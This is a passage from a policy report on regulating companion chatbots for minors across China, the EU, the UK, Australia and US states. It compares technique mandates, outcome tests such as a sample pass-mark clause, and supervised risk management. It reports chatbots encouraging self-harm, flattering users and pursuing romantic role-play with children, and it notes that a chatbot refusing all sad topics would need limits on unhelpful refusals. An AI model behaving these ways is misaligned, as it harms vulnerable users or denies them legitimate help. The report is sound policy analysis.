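| Audits of minors' data | Every year | No fixed frequency |
| Older users | No virtual relatives | Guidance and safety warnings |
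| Minors | General safeguards, such as parental consent | No virtual relatives or partners; parental consent for other companions under the age of 14 |
| Penalties | Mainly warnings and orders to correct | Also fines and suspension of services |

The change to the human takeover provision matters most for the choice between techniques and outcomes. The draft named that specific technique, while the final text requires "necessary intervention measures" and leaves most of the method to the operator. Geopolitechs attributes this and the other relaxations to pragmatism, an inference from the two texts rather than an official explanation.

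Staffing is another plausible reason. Fraser and colleagues cite figures from OpenAI that imply more than a million suicide-related conversations a week on ChatGPT. If a person had to take over each of a million weekly conversations for twenty minutes, a company would need more than 8,000 full-time employees. Smaller Chinese services would need far fewer, but they would still need someone on duty at all hours.

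The final measures still contain several technique mandates. An operator must remind users about the time after two hours of continuous use, and Geopolitechs lists no change to this rule from the draft. If a user shows signs of overdependence, the operator must use a pop-up or something similarly conspicuous to tell them that the content comes from an AI. The chatbot must stop promptly when the user asks to leave. Operators must also offer a special mode for minors with optional time limits, but the measures don't impose a fixed cap like the one China applies to video games.

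The strictest new rule bans a type of product, so operators can't offer minors a virtual girlfriend or mother, however careful its replies are. A virtual friend seems to remain legal, with a parent's consent if the child is under 14. This distinction is easy to apply to a character advertised as a girlfriend, but harder when a "friend" becomes flirtatious after a month.

Some of the prohibitions refer to effects on users. In the translation, the measures forbid operators from "excessively catering to users", making them emotionally dependent or addicted, and harming their relationships with other people. Read literally, this means a violation requires damage to the user's relationships as well as excessive catering. The measures include no method for measuring that damage. The maximum fine also depends on effects. It is normally 100,000 yuan, but rises to 200,000 yuan (roughly US$30,000)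 if the violation has harmed someone's life or health.

Much of the rest sets out procedures. An operator must submit a security assessment when it launches a service or adds human-like features, and again when it passes 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how the operator identifies and helps users in extreme situations, as well as users' ages and time spent on the service. Provincial officials review the reports each year and can inspect the company. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment before they list it. Officials therefore receive some of the data they would need for an outcome requirement, particularly on time spent, but the measures set no level a company must reach.

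### The EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act regulates companion chatbots mainly through disclosure. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Like the notices in US state laws, this duty is cheap to meet and easy to check, but it does little for the many users who already know. Fraser and colleagues describe it as the only obligation the Act places on companion chatbots. The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit a person's age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban could cover an extreme case, but a regulator would have to show both the manipulation and the likely harm.

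In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree. An age limit would restrict who can use the chatbots but would not make them safer for the people still allowed to use them.

The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 was designed for search engines and for services where users share content with each other. The Act treats a social network post that someone generates with a chatbot as the user's own content, according to Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act*. But a private conversation between a child and a companion app may fall outside the Act, because nobody else sees it. Ministers plan to bring these one-to-one conversations under the Act's rules on illegal and harmful content, according to TeckNexus' *UK Online Safety Act*.

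The government also said in 2026 that it would bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots. Like China's ban on virtual partners, this would require operators to check ages and regulators to decide what counts as romantic. A definition based on how a company markets its product would not cover a general assistant that plays a boyfriend on request, while one based on what the chatbot can do might require age checks for most general assistants.

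The UK government proposed letting ministers amend the Online Safety Act later through secondary legislation, which Parliament examines less closely, instead of writing detailed chatbot duties into the Crime and Policing Bill. It also promised a progress report by December 2026. One speaker, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), called the proposal "entirely inadequate" because the power focused on illegal content and left out designs that foster emotional dependency in children. The speaker wanted clear statutory duties requiring companies to assess their risks in advance. Ministers could act faster with the new power than with another bill, but until they use it, operators won't know what they have to do.

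### Enforcement so far

Australia's best-documented enforcement began before its code took effect. In October 2025 eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they protected children. A company that failed to answer risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

In its report on the answers, eSafety said that none of the four had robust age checks and that three did not direct users to crisis support when they detected self-harm in a user's messages. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. By the time of the report, Character.AI had introduced age assurance in Australia and removed its chat function for under-18s, Chub AI had withdrawn from the country, and Nomi had promised better age assurance. Chai had put its companions behind a subscription, which may keep out children without a bank card but does not verify users' ages.

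The report mentions no fines. It shows that a regulator can get changes by demanding information, although Character.AI was also facing lawsuits in the United States and might have changed its service anyway. The findings rest mainly on the companies' own answers about their safeguards. They don't include a failure rate for any of the four chatbots, so readers can't tell how much safer the surviving services became.

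Companies now face penalties of up to A$49.5 million if they breach a direction to comply with the code. China's measures have applied only since July, so there has been little time to enforce them. Europe's best-known penalty was imposed under privacy law. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million, partly because it lacked age verification.

### Expertise, powers and the form of a rule

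Fraser and colleagues compare Australia's code with the first New York and California laws and with OpenAI's own safety policies. Legislators can act quickly and with democratic authority, but they may not know which safeguards are workable. OpenAI has the technical knowledge, but no one can enforce its promises. Fraser and colleagues prefer Australia's mixed approach, in which companies contribute their knowledge and a regulator can punish them. They acknowledge that the close contact this requires may lead the regulator to favour the industry.

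A process requirement is worth much more if someone can recognise a bad risk assessment. eSafety specialises in online safety, and Chinese officials can inspect a company or order it to stop a service. A US state attorney general enforces many unrelated laws and may find it easier to check for a break reminder than to judge a risk assessment. This probably explains part of the difference between the regimes, but not all of it. California requires risk assessments under Adam's Law without a regulator like eSafety, and China still prescribes a two-hour reminder despite its officials' powers.

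China may also be able to word its prohibitions so loosely because officials can summon a company's head for an interview and tell the company what to change, so the rules don't have to cover every case in advance. Australia's new Act is also loosely worded, but companies there can expect to argue about its meaning in court, with far more money at stake.

Despite their expertise, neither Australia nor China requires operators to meet a measured result. A numerical limit would need a common test, and both countries let operators assess themselves by their own methods. When eSafety can start collecting reports under the code in 2027, one operator may have tested single messages and another month-long conversations. eSafety could compare their failure rates only if it had first told them to run the same test.

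## The case for mandating specific techniques

In the United States, legislators, bereaved parents and child-safety groups have led the campaign for laws that require specific safeguards. They want protections in force before anyone agrees on how to measure a chatbot's safety. They rarely distinguish between requiring techniques and banning outputs, and the bills they support usually do both, so some of their arguments fit one kind of rule better than the other.

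### Acting before the measurements exist

Steve Padilla, the state senator who introduced Adam's Law in California, thinks legislators waited too long to regulate social media. In April 2026, he said that with chatbots "the stakes are too high to make the same mistakes again". His co-author Rebecca Bauer-Kahan called Adam Raine's death "a warning" rather than an edge case. Both statements appear in *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, from Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's office. Raine's mother testified for the bill, and his parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward" when it passed, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Padilla's office.

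Many children already use these products. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion, and about a third of those users had felt uncomfortable with something it said or did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill as it stood in late June, cites a lower estimate that about half of teenagers use companions and 11% do so daily. Eleven percent of American teenagers would be more than two million children.

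Measuring outcomes will take longer than mandating techniques. TechNet, a technology trade group, told the committee that there was "no empirical record" of whether California's first chatbot law was working, because operators don't have to start reporting until July 2027. TechNet meant this as a reason to hold off, but supporters of the bill can use it to argue that waiting for evidence will leave children unprotected for years. In *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), J. B. Branch makes a similar point about social media, saying that the industry kept asking for more research and Congress let decades pass.

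Urgency is a good argument against waiting for effect measures, since a study of whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier has to follow them for months or years. It is a much weaker argument against output measures. Peart and colleagues have already tested six models for missed signs of distress, and a regulator could probably commission a similar test within a year. Urgency is also not a reason to require one safeguard rather than another.

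### Rules that anyone can check

A time limit is easy to check, since a parent can use a clock to see whether a chat stops after an hour, while a failure rate is much easier to dispute. Suppose an attorney general runs 10,000 test conversations and finds 40 replies that encourage self-harm. The company can answer that the testers wrote unrealistic messages, that the graders were too strict and that it has since replaced the model. It would have far less room to dispute a charge that children's chats run past the legal limit.

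Distrust of the companies makes mandating techniques more attractive. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 2023* (2026), James Steyer said that California's bills "go after the design" and that the companies "cannot be trusted to grade their own homework". He was arguing for independent audits, but the same worry applies to any safety test that a company designs for itself. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, praised New York's second law because lawmakers, the attorney general and children's advocates wrote it, "not … the industry it regulates". More than 300 mental health practitioners in the state endorsed the bill.

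Mandating specific techniques should also help small firms, because they would know exactly what to build. The best evidence comes from opponents of the California bill. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that risk assessments and audits would cost startups disproportionately. A coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce objected to a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies and asked for rules against "specific, identifiable conduct" instead. A two-person startup can program a one-hour limit in a few days, but it would struggle to pay clinicians to grade 3,000 test conversations.

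TechNet nonetheless called the time limits and other default settings "overly prescriptive". Industry groups therefore object to some rules for being vague and to others for being precise. These complaints are compatible if the groups want a short list of precise rules that suit every product.

### Replies that are wrong whatever their effects

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the major chatbot companies about reports from parents. Some reports described chatbots with adult personas that pursued romantic relationships with children and told them to hide it. The attorneys general wrote that even one such conversation would be troubling. The committee's staff argued that an adult who said most of the things the California bill barred would probably face criminal or civil liability.

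Measuring outcomes is the wrong way to regulate romantic role-play between chatbots and children, because the objection to it doesn't depend on its effects. If a careful study of 5,000 14-year-olds found that such role-play left them, on average, no lonelier and no more anxious, few parents would want it legalised as a result. Support for a prohibition is also broad. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that even this relatively mild federal bill would bar romantic interactions with children.

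People agree on banning chatbots from romance with children, but not on much beyond that. CFT, a union of educators and other school staff in California, wanted the state to forbid chatbots from simulating "emotional intimacy, affection, or friendship" with children. A chatbot that tells a ten-year-old it is proud of her for finishing a book isn't obviously doing anything wrong, so a ban on that reply needs evidence of harm. Even with a ban on romance, a regulator has to decide how many failures to tolerate, since no chatbot is perfectly reliable.

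### A chatbot that does not act like a person

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed a technique mandate that covers the chatbot's whole manner. ARI's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* asks Congress to require a default setting for everyone under 18, with four components:

- the chatbot consistently identifies itself as an automated system;
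- it uses an informational tone, without first-person language that suggests a bond;
- it expresses no emotions and makes no promises of loyalty;
- it does not simulate a personality or closeness.

If a 15-year-old writes that she failed a maths test and feels stupid, a typical companion chatbot might reply that it is sorry and will always be there for her. Under ARI's default, it could explain how to review her mistakes and suggest talking to her teacher.

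A verified guardian could turn the setting off. A company could offer a more human-like style from the start if the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had found its safety testing robust. ARI's plan is more flexible than most technique mandates because a company can earn an exemption with evidence. ARI doesn't specify what result the tests would have to show. It wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards for the US government, to study how different kinds of reply affect people and write guidance.

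ARI cites a study of a digital learning assistant in which most of the children's messages were social rather than educational. More than 40% of the social messages were sexually explicit or flirtatious, contained swearing, or referred to drugs or violence. This supports applying the rule to homework tools as well as companion apps. In another study, adolescents who preferred a chatbot with a "relational" style had higher stress and anxiety. That is weaker evidence, since anxious teenagers may seek out warmth, and some may benefit from it.

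ARI argues that children would lose little, because a chatbot doesn't need a simulated persona to provide information or help with creative work. This is plausible for help with algebra, but less so for a shy 14-year-old who wants to rehearse asking someone to a dance. In the Common Sense Media survey that Branch cites, 7% of teenage users said they used companions to practise social skills.

### Keeping minors out

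The most extreme technique mandate excludes minors altogether. Because children are not supposed to use the chatbot at all, nobody has to decide which replies are safe for them.

Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) recommended that no one under 18 use AI companions, concluding that the risks were unacceptable after testing Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other products with experts from Stanford's medical school. The group took that recommendation to state legislators, according to Pluribus News' *Safety group to legislators*. Branch favours a federal ban on "emotionally immersive" companions for minors, especially those that encourage private conversations without adult oversight, and compares it to the age limits on tobacco, alcohol and gambling. The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced with co-sponsors from both parties, would impose such a ban.

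In 2025, California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred operators from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. The state's pediatricians' association and more than two dozen other groups supported it, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. Governor Newsom called the harms "abhorrent" but vetoed the bill because it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban". Connecticut has since adopted similar wording.

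Common Sense Media now supports less than a full ban on minors using companion chatbots. In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, Steyer said that no one under 18 should use "unsafe" companions. The group also backed Adam's Law, which lets children use companions that have safeguards. This may reflect what legislatures are willing to pass more than a change in the group's views.

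Legislators can exclude minors without knowing which feature causes the harm. But exclusion relies entirely on age assurance. A 15-year-old who gets past the check will be treated as an adult, without the time limits or restrictions on replies that a child's account would have had.

### Objections to time limits, age checks and bans

The most detailed case against these measures is *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (August 2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. It supports requiring crisis referrals when a user shows signs of suicidal thinking but rejects most of the other techniques in current laws. For example, ITIF expects users to click past warnings as they do cookie banners.

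ITIF calls government time caps "a blunt mandate that undermines parental authority". It would rather have companies offer controls and let parents decide, and it points out that children can evade a limit by using a second account or a friend's. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supports Adam's Law, had already responded to the point about parents. It told the Assembly committee that strict defaults help those who "cannot realistically keep up with every new parental control".

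That reply is fairly convincing, because under Adam's Law a parent who dislikes the limits can change them, though the point about evasion still stands. The two sides disagree mainly about children whose parents never open the settings. ITIF's approach leaves those children with whatever the company chose, while California's gives them two hours a day. There may be many such children, since ARI cites research showing that most users keep default settings.

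The two sides disagree less about age checks than they appear to. ITIF objects to making every user prove their age, partly because ID checks reveal people's identities and some adults have no ID. It prefers a "child flag" that a parent sets once on a device and that apps can read. California's age signal works much the same way. ITIF's objection applies more strongly to New York's second law and the GUARD Act, which may require operators to check adults too.

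ITIF's main argument against bans is that they would cut children off from support available at any hour. It cites a study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental health advice, and notes that shortages of mental health professionals in rural America affect more than 122 million people. The National Alliance on Mental Illness in New York State, which welcomed the state's bill, answered this kind of argument by saying that AI tools "are not a substitute for mental health care", though it accepted that some can help. The case for a ban depends heavily on whether a lonely teenager with no therapist is better off with a chatbot than with nothing, and neither side has shown which is true.

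ITIF also has a good reply to the comparison with tobacco. Cigarettes of every brand harm children, but chatbots differ widely, as the tests by Peart and colleagues showed, and a ban would treat all chatbots alike.

ITIF is less persuasive on flattery. It cites a study in *Science* that found people prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad, and concludes that legislators shouldn't take away what users want. The committee's analysis cites another finding from the same study, that a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. If users like flattery that harms them, companies have little commercial reason to remove it, which is an argument for regulation.

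### When naming a technique makes sense

Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that making companies plan for and manage their own risks can work well when the companies differ from one another and results are hard to monitor. If results are hard to monitor but the companies are alike and a safe technique is known, legislators can mandate that technique instead. For example, a law can require guards on circular saws because saws cut in much the same way in every workshop, the guard fits nearly all of them, and measuring results would mean waiting for people to be injured.

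Chatbot companies differ considerably. As TechNet pointed out, California's one-hour limit covers general assistants as well as companion apps. APPAM, an association of public policy researchers, has published a similar observation about new technology firms in general. Governor Hochul seems to accept the point in some cases. In November 2026, less than a month after signing New York's ban on unsafe features, she vetoed a bill that would have required accuracy warnings on all generative AI, calling it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach", according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026).

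But companies that differ in most respects can still need the same safeguard, so the test makes more sense when applied to one safeguard at a time. The answers below are judgements that could change with evidence on how well each safeguard works.

| Safeguard | Is a safe version known? | Does one version suit most chatbots? | Is the result costly to observe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a crisis line | Largely | Yes | Yes: the child may or may not call |
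| No notifications at night | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | The wording, but not the interval | Yes | Yes |
| One-hour and two-hour limits | No | No | Yes |
| Memory off by default | No: memory can also reveal distress | No | Yes |
| ARI's non-personified default | Partly | Mostly, but not for role-play exercises | Partly: the style is easy to observe, attachment is not |
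| Detecting suicidal messages | No: methods differ in quality | No | No: test messages reveal the failure rate |

Showing users a crisis line best meets all three conditions, and it is also the technique ITIF accepts. A ban on notifications at night meets them nearly as well, and little would be lost if it didn't help. Time limits and memory rules meet them poorly, although they are among the most prominent parts of Adam's Law. Detecting suicidal messages is the clearest case for requiring a measured result instead, so a good crisis rule might require the crisis line referral and set a minimum detection rate.

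Supporters of technique mandates can also cite a precedent in environmental law. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, which defends technology-based regulation, Congress first regulated toxic water pollution by the risk it posed, then switched to that approach. But the Center describes technology-based controls as limits on each source's emissions, which a polluter can meet by cutting its own pollution or, under a trading scheme, by buying credits. The precedent therefore supports abandoning standards based on effects more than it supports prescribing a device. The closest equivalent for chatbots would be a maximum rate of harmful replies, set at a level that good existing safeguards can achieve.

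## The case for requiring measurable outcomes

Rules that require a result but leave the method open are at least as old as the Code of Hammurabi, under which builders had to "make the walls solid". *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003), which cites this example, summarises a Harvard workshop where researchers and officials from a dozen government agencies compared their experience of such rules.

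The case for a law that requires only measurable outcomes comes largely from scholars of regulation and people writing about AI in general. The groups campaigning over companion chatbots mostly want other kinds of rules. Common Sense Media, ARI and ITIF each support at least one specific technique or ban, and none of them asks for an outcome-only law.

### Leaving the method to the company

If a law limited how often a chatbot may encourage self-harm, one operator might retrain its model, another might add a second model that checks each reply before the user sees it, and a third might pass worrying chats to a human. Each could look for the cheapest method that works, and operators know their own systems far better than legislators do.

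Laws that mandate techniques also give companies no legal reason to go beyond the required safeguard. If the best and worst models in the distress test by Peart and colleagues all displayed the same notice every three hours, a law requiring that notice would treat them alike.

A rule that requires a result can also remain useful after the technology changes. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, points out that US vehicle standards were written for human drivers, and one requires a foot control for the brakes. In January 2018, General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car. The regulator took 15 months to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020. ICLE would instead require vehicles to show that they can keep their lane and avoid obstacles. Similarly, California's one-hour limit is designed for chats that come in sessions, which may not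 be how a teenager uses a voice companion worn all day. A limit on harmful replies would still apply to that product, though someone would have to write new test conversations. For AI, ICLE would rather rely on existing laws and gather evidence before anyone writes new rules.

The best argument for requiring measurable outcomes from chatbots is that the public would learn more about whether the law works. Several people at the Harvard workshop said that a prescriptive rule can be a "fig leaf", because nobody may know how much safety it delivers. A quarterly test would have supplied the record that TechNet found missing for California's first chatbot law. An output measure would show whether chatbots were behaving better, but the law would need an effect measure to show whether children were safer.

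### The official preference for performance standards

Federal law already favours this kind of rule for ordinary consumer goods. Section 7(a) of the Consumer Product Safety Act allows the Consumer Product Safety Commission's standards to contain two types of requirement: those for warnings and instructions, and "Requirements expressed in terms of performance requirements" (GovInfo's official compilation, *Consumer Product Safety Act*, 2025).

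The original Act was less strict: it let the Commission regulate a product's composition, design, construction or packaging, and called for performance requirements only where feasible. Congress deleted both provisions in 1981, according to the amendment notes in Justia's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2056*. But Congress departed from its preference for performance requirements in 1990, when it told the Commission to require an extra feature or device against entrapment on automatic garage doors if the industry's standard didn't add one.

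Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, applies a similar preference to federal agencies generally. It says that, "to the extent feasible", they must "specify performance objectives, rather than specifying the behavior or manner of compliance".

The 1993 order is still in effect, but it matters less than it did. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) explain in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that newer orders have changed how agencies apply it, including one that requires them to repeal ten rules for each new one. However, an order published in the Federal Register (2025) extended the 1993 order to independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission. OMB's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* lists a proposed rule that OMB received in August 2026.

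Neither the Act's clause nor the order binds state legislatures, which have written most of the chatbot rules, and neither is evidence that performance standards work better. Several people at the Harvard workshop thought such standards were preferable in the vast majority of situations. But Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead searched the literature, asked colleagues and wrote to an international mailing list, and found no systematic study comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule.

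### Precision, distance from the harm and proof

Performance standards vary widely. According to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, people at the Federal Aviation Administration used to say that the purest one is "Be safe." A chatbot law with only this requirement would technically mandate an outcome, but in practice it would impose a general duty of care. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead describe several ways these standards differ, and three of them matter most for chatbots.

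Rules differ first in their precision. A loose rule might require a railway to keep plants beside the track from becoming a fire hazard, while a tight one might require it to keep them at least three feet away. An inspector can check the tight rule with a tape measure. The loose rule gives both the railway and the inspector more discretion, and many companies dislike such rules because they can't predict how an inspector will apply them.

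Standards also differ in how close their target is to the harm. Regulators can set a target for a river's water quality or limit what each factory discharges into it. People care about the river, but a single factory controls only its own discharge. For chatbots, an effect measure is like the river target and an output measure is like the discharge limit. To set the best discharge limit, a regulator has to know how much harm each amount does, and nobody knows this for flattery or simulated affection. The workshop discussed basing limits instead on what known technology can achieve, which for chatbots could mean the failure rate of the better models on the market.

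The third difference is whether the regulator measures compliance or predicts it. A monitor in a smokestack measures emissions continuously, but a nuclear plant's safety in a rare accident has to be predicted with a simulation. Test conversations fall between the two, because a real chatbot talks to a simulated child. One person at the workshop worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which companies interpret their models and data in ways that favour their plans. Sampling real chats would be closer to monitoring a smokestack, but someone would have to read children's private conversations.

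### Pass marks and medical trials

The simplest outcome requirement for chatbots would be a pass mark on independent test conversations. A laboratory would run the same test on every chatbot and publish the failure rates, and operators could not offer children a chatbot that failed. The test would need many more scenarios than the nine that Peart and colleagues wrote.

A more demanding model comes from medicine. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) contrasts chatbots with drugs and medical devices, which need evidence of safety and effectiveness before they go on sale. Applied literally to chatbots, that standard would require an operator to show in a trial that teenagers who used its chatbot were no worse off than similar teenagers who didn't. This would be an effect measure, with the burden of proof on the company. Brookings doesn't go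 that far. It proposes keeping minors away from AI companions and removing addictive features.

The obvious problem with a trial is how long it takes. Brookings estimates that the process takes about nine years for a drug and seven for a device. A seven-year process that began when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would finish in late 2029, long after OpenAI had replaced the model. ICLE describes a partial solution that the Food and Drug Administration already uses for medical software. The manufacturer states in advance what it plans to change and how it will check each change, and can then update the product within those limits. A chatbot regulator could do the same, but it would then be approving the operator's testing procedures as much as any result.

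### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that governments set the required outcomes and let private regulators compete over how to achieve them. A government would license several private regulators, which would sell their services to the companies they oversee. Each regulator would turn the government's goals into technical requirements for its clients. To keep its licence, it would have to show that its approach achieves those goals.

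A state might set a maximum failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for companion chatbots. One private regulator might tell its clients to restrict their chatbots' memory, while another might require a model that checks every reply. A regulator whose clients kept exceeding the limit would lose its licence.

Companies may pick the most lenient regulator, so Hadfield and Clark want governments to have enough expertise to judge the results and a realistic threat of revoking a regulator's licence. The proposal moves the choice of safeguards out of government, but a state would still need a good test of the results, which is the hardest measurement problem. The goals could also be loose, since their earlier *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) allows "metrics or principles".

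California adopted part of this idea in SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The law requires a state agency to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" by 2028. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that the bill author's office and its sponsor, Fathom, call it the first state framework of its kind. Newsom also signed a bill creating a registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

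SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is not an outcome requirement because the state sets no result for an AI system to achieve. Verifiers propose their own metrics, and no company has to hire a verifier. The agency can remove a verifier for conflicts of interest, poor records or doubtful competence, but the listed grounds don't include harm from systems that the verifier had assessed favourably.

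Earlier versions of the law went further. The law firm Pillsbury describes one that would have given certified developers a defence against some civil claims. Another would have had a state commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly analysis. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in court but doesn't settle the case. Verifiers must also summarise their methods in annual reports, which could at least give legislators some tests to choose from.

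### A sample clause

A state that wanted to set a pass mark for encouragement of self-harm could write something like this:

> An operator may offer a companion chatbot to minors only if the chatbot has passed its most recent safety test. It passes if it encourages self-harm, or explains how to do it, in no more than 4 of 10,000 conversations. A laboratory appointed by the attorney general shall write and run the conversations, in which simulated users aged 13 to 17 show signs of distress over at least 20 turns. Two clinicians shall grade every reply that the laboratory flags, and a third shall settle disagreements. The operator shall repeat the test every three months and before releasing a substantially modified version. An operator that offers minors an untested or failing chatbot shall pay $5,000 for each minor who uses it.

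Each part reflects a choice that a legislature could have made differently.

| Part | Choice in the clause | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Count encouragement and instructions | Also count missed signs of distress, on which graders will disagree more |
| Threshold | A fixed number | Match the best chatbots on the market, which tightens the rule over time but makes it harder to plan for |
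| Test population | Distressed teenagers | Typical teenagers, whose chats would go wrong less often and require a larger test |
| Tester | A laboratory that the state appoints | The operator, at lower cost and with less public trust |
| Timing | Every three months and before major changes | Only before release, which misses later deterioration |
| Penalty | A fixed sum per child, however careful the operator was | Penalties only for negligence, which revives arguments about "reasonable measures" |

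A chatbot that refused to discuss anything sad would pass the metric, so a law using it would also need to limit unhelpful refusals.

The threshold is set at 4 failures to allow for chance, since the aim is a true failure rate below 1 in 1,000. At exactly 1 in 1,000, 10,000 independent conversations would produce 10 failures on average, and 4 or fewer only about 3% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the chatbot meets the target. But a chatbot with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the target rate, would fail the test 56% of the time. Even at 1 in 5,000, it would have about a one in five chance of failing at least one of the four tests in a year. A limit of 10 failures would be fairer to good operators, but a chatbot exactly at the target rate would then pass 58% of the time. The legislature has to decide whether it is worse to fail a chatbot that meets the target or to pass one that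 doesn't, and it would probably need a rule on retests.

An outcome requirement also has to state an acceptable number of failures, which is politically difficult. If 1 in 1,000 of the million or more suicide-related conversations on ChatGPT each week went wrong, there would be at least 1,000 failures a week. A flat prohibition avoids naming a number, but failures would still happen.

### Too many uses to test

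Coglianese himself doubts that performance standards suit general-purpose AI. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare these systems to a Swiss army knife. People use the systems for so many purposes, with so many different risks, that regulators would struggle to monitor the results. Coglianese and Crum would rather make companies manage their own risks.

The sample clause partly answers this objection because it tests for one serious failure, which a regulator can check without studying everything people do with a chatbot. But this answer gets weaker as the list of failures grows. Testing for each of the fourteen kinds of reply in Adam's Law in 10,000 conversations, four times a year, would take 560,000 conversations per chatbot. Measured limits are therefore most practical for a few of the worst failures.

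Small firms may still prefer to be told which technique to use. Several people at the Harvard workshop favoured a compromise called an equivalency clause, which names a technique but lets a company use another if it can show comparable results. A state could keep the one-hour limit, for example, and waive it for operators that pass a test for the harm the limit is meant to prevent. A similar test could define "effective guardrails" in the memory exception of Adam's Law.

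## The case for supervised risk management or a general duty of care

Legislators have to know in advance what might go wrong before they can mandate a safeguard or set a failure rate, and some scholars think this is too much to expect of them. Coglianese and Crum would require companies to find and manage the risks of their own products under a regulator's supervision. Fraser and colleagues would add a general duty of care towards users. Either approach could cover harms that legislators hadn't foreseen, such as teenagers using a homework assistant to plan fasts. But companies couldn't tell exactly what they had to do by reading the law.

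### Why fixed rules suit AI badly

Coglianese and Crum begin by pointing out how much AI systems vary. Developers build them differently, and training is so complex that even repeating it with the same settings can't produce exactly the same model. People use a single model for many purposes, from checking contracts to creating digital friends. The resulting problems have little in common, so a lawyer who relies on an invented court case needs a different remedy from a teenager who is harming herself.

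This variety makes it hard to prescribe techniques, because a regulator would have to foresee the uses and know which design choice prevents each problem. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in AI models. A model could still discriminate by relying on zip codes, and the ban might stop developers from checking whether it did. Similarly, a law could forbid a chatbot from telling a child "I love you", but the chatbot could simulate a romance in many other ways.

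A regulator can set a performance standard without knowing how a system works, but it has to define the problem and test for it. Coglianese and Crum think this is feasible for narrow tasks, such as braking a car. It can fail for a general model, as in their example of a restaurant that uses one to take orders. A test of whether orders reach the kitchen correctly would not cover customers' questions to the model about life-threatening allergies.

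Governments could also require companies to publish test results without setting a pass mark. If every company ran the same test, parents could compare chatbots, and companies might compete to improve. But a company could train its chatbot to do well on the test without making it much safer, and few parents would read a technical report.

An advantage of liability is that nobody needs to identify the dangerous feature beforehand, because a court can look at what happened and decide who should pay. But the court acts only after someone has been hurt, and uncertainty about its decision may weaken the incentive to prevent harm. The injured person may also struggle to prove what caused the harm, or whether the model's developer, the company that adapted it or the user was at fault.

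The remaining option is a process requirement, which Coglianese and Crum call management-based regulation. They consider it arguably the only strategy that can handle so much variety, though they would combine it with others.

Their argument is a good reason not to rely on pass marks alone, but a weaker reason to have none. They accept performance standards for narrow tasks, and testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm is about as narrow.

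### Planning, testing and correcting

Under management-based regulation, the operator of a homework assistant might have to do the following:

- **Plan:** find out how children use the assistant, including for purposes it wasn't designed for, and write down what could go wrong.
- **Test:** try to provoke those failures before release, and check that the safeguards work.
- **Document:** record the results, the changes it made and its reasons.
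- **Correct:** give users a way to report problems, fix what they find and revise the plan.

The operator would then repeat the cycle. If its staff noticed that teenagers were asking for help with fasting, they would add the risk to the plan, write test conversations about it and change the chatbot's replies, without anyone having to amend a statute. The regulator or an outside auditor would check the plan and whether the operator followed it, and would conduct emergency audits for dangerous defects.

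Adam's Law and Australia's industry code already require parts of this cycle. California's requirement is less continuous than the cycle Coglianese and Crum have in mind, because an operator must write a risk assessment only before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. If teenagers start using an unchanged chatbot in a dangerous way, that alone doesn't trigger a new assessment.

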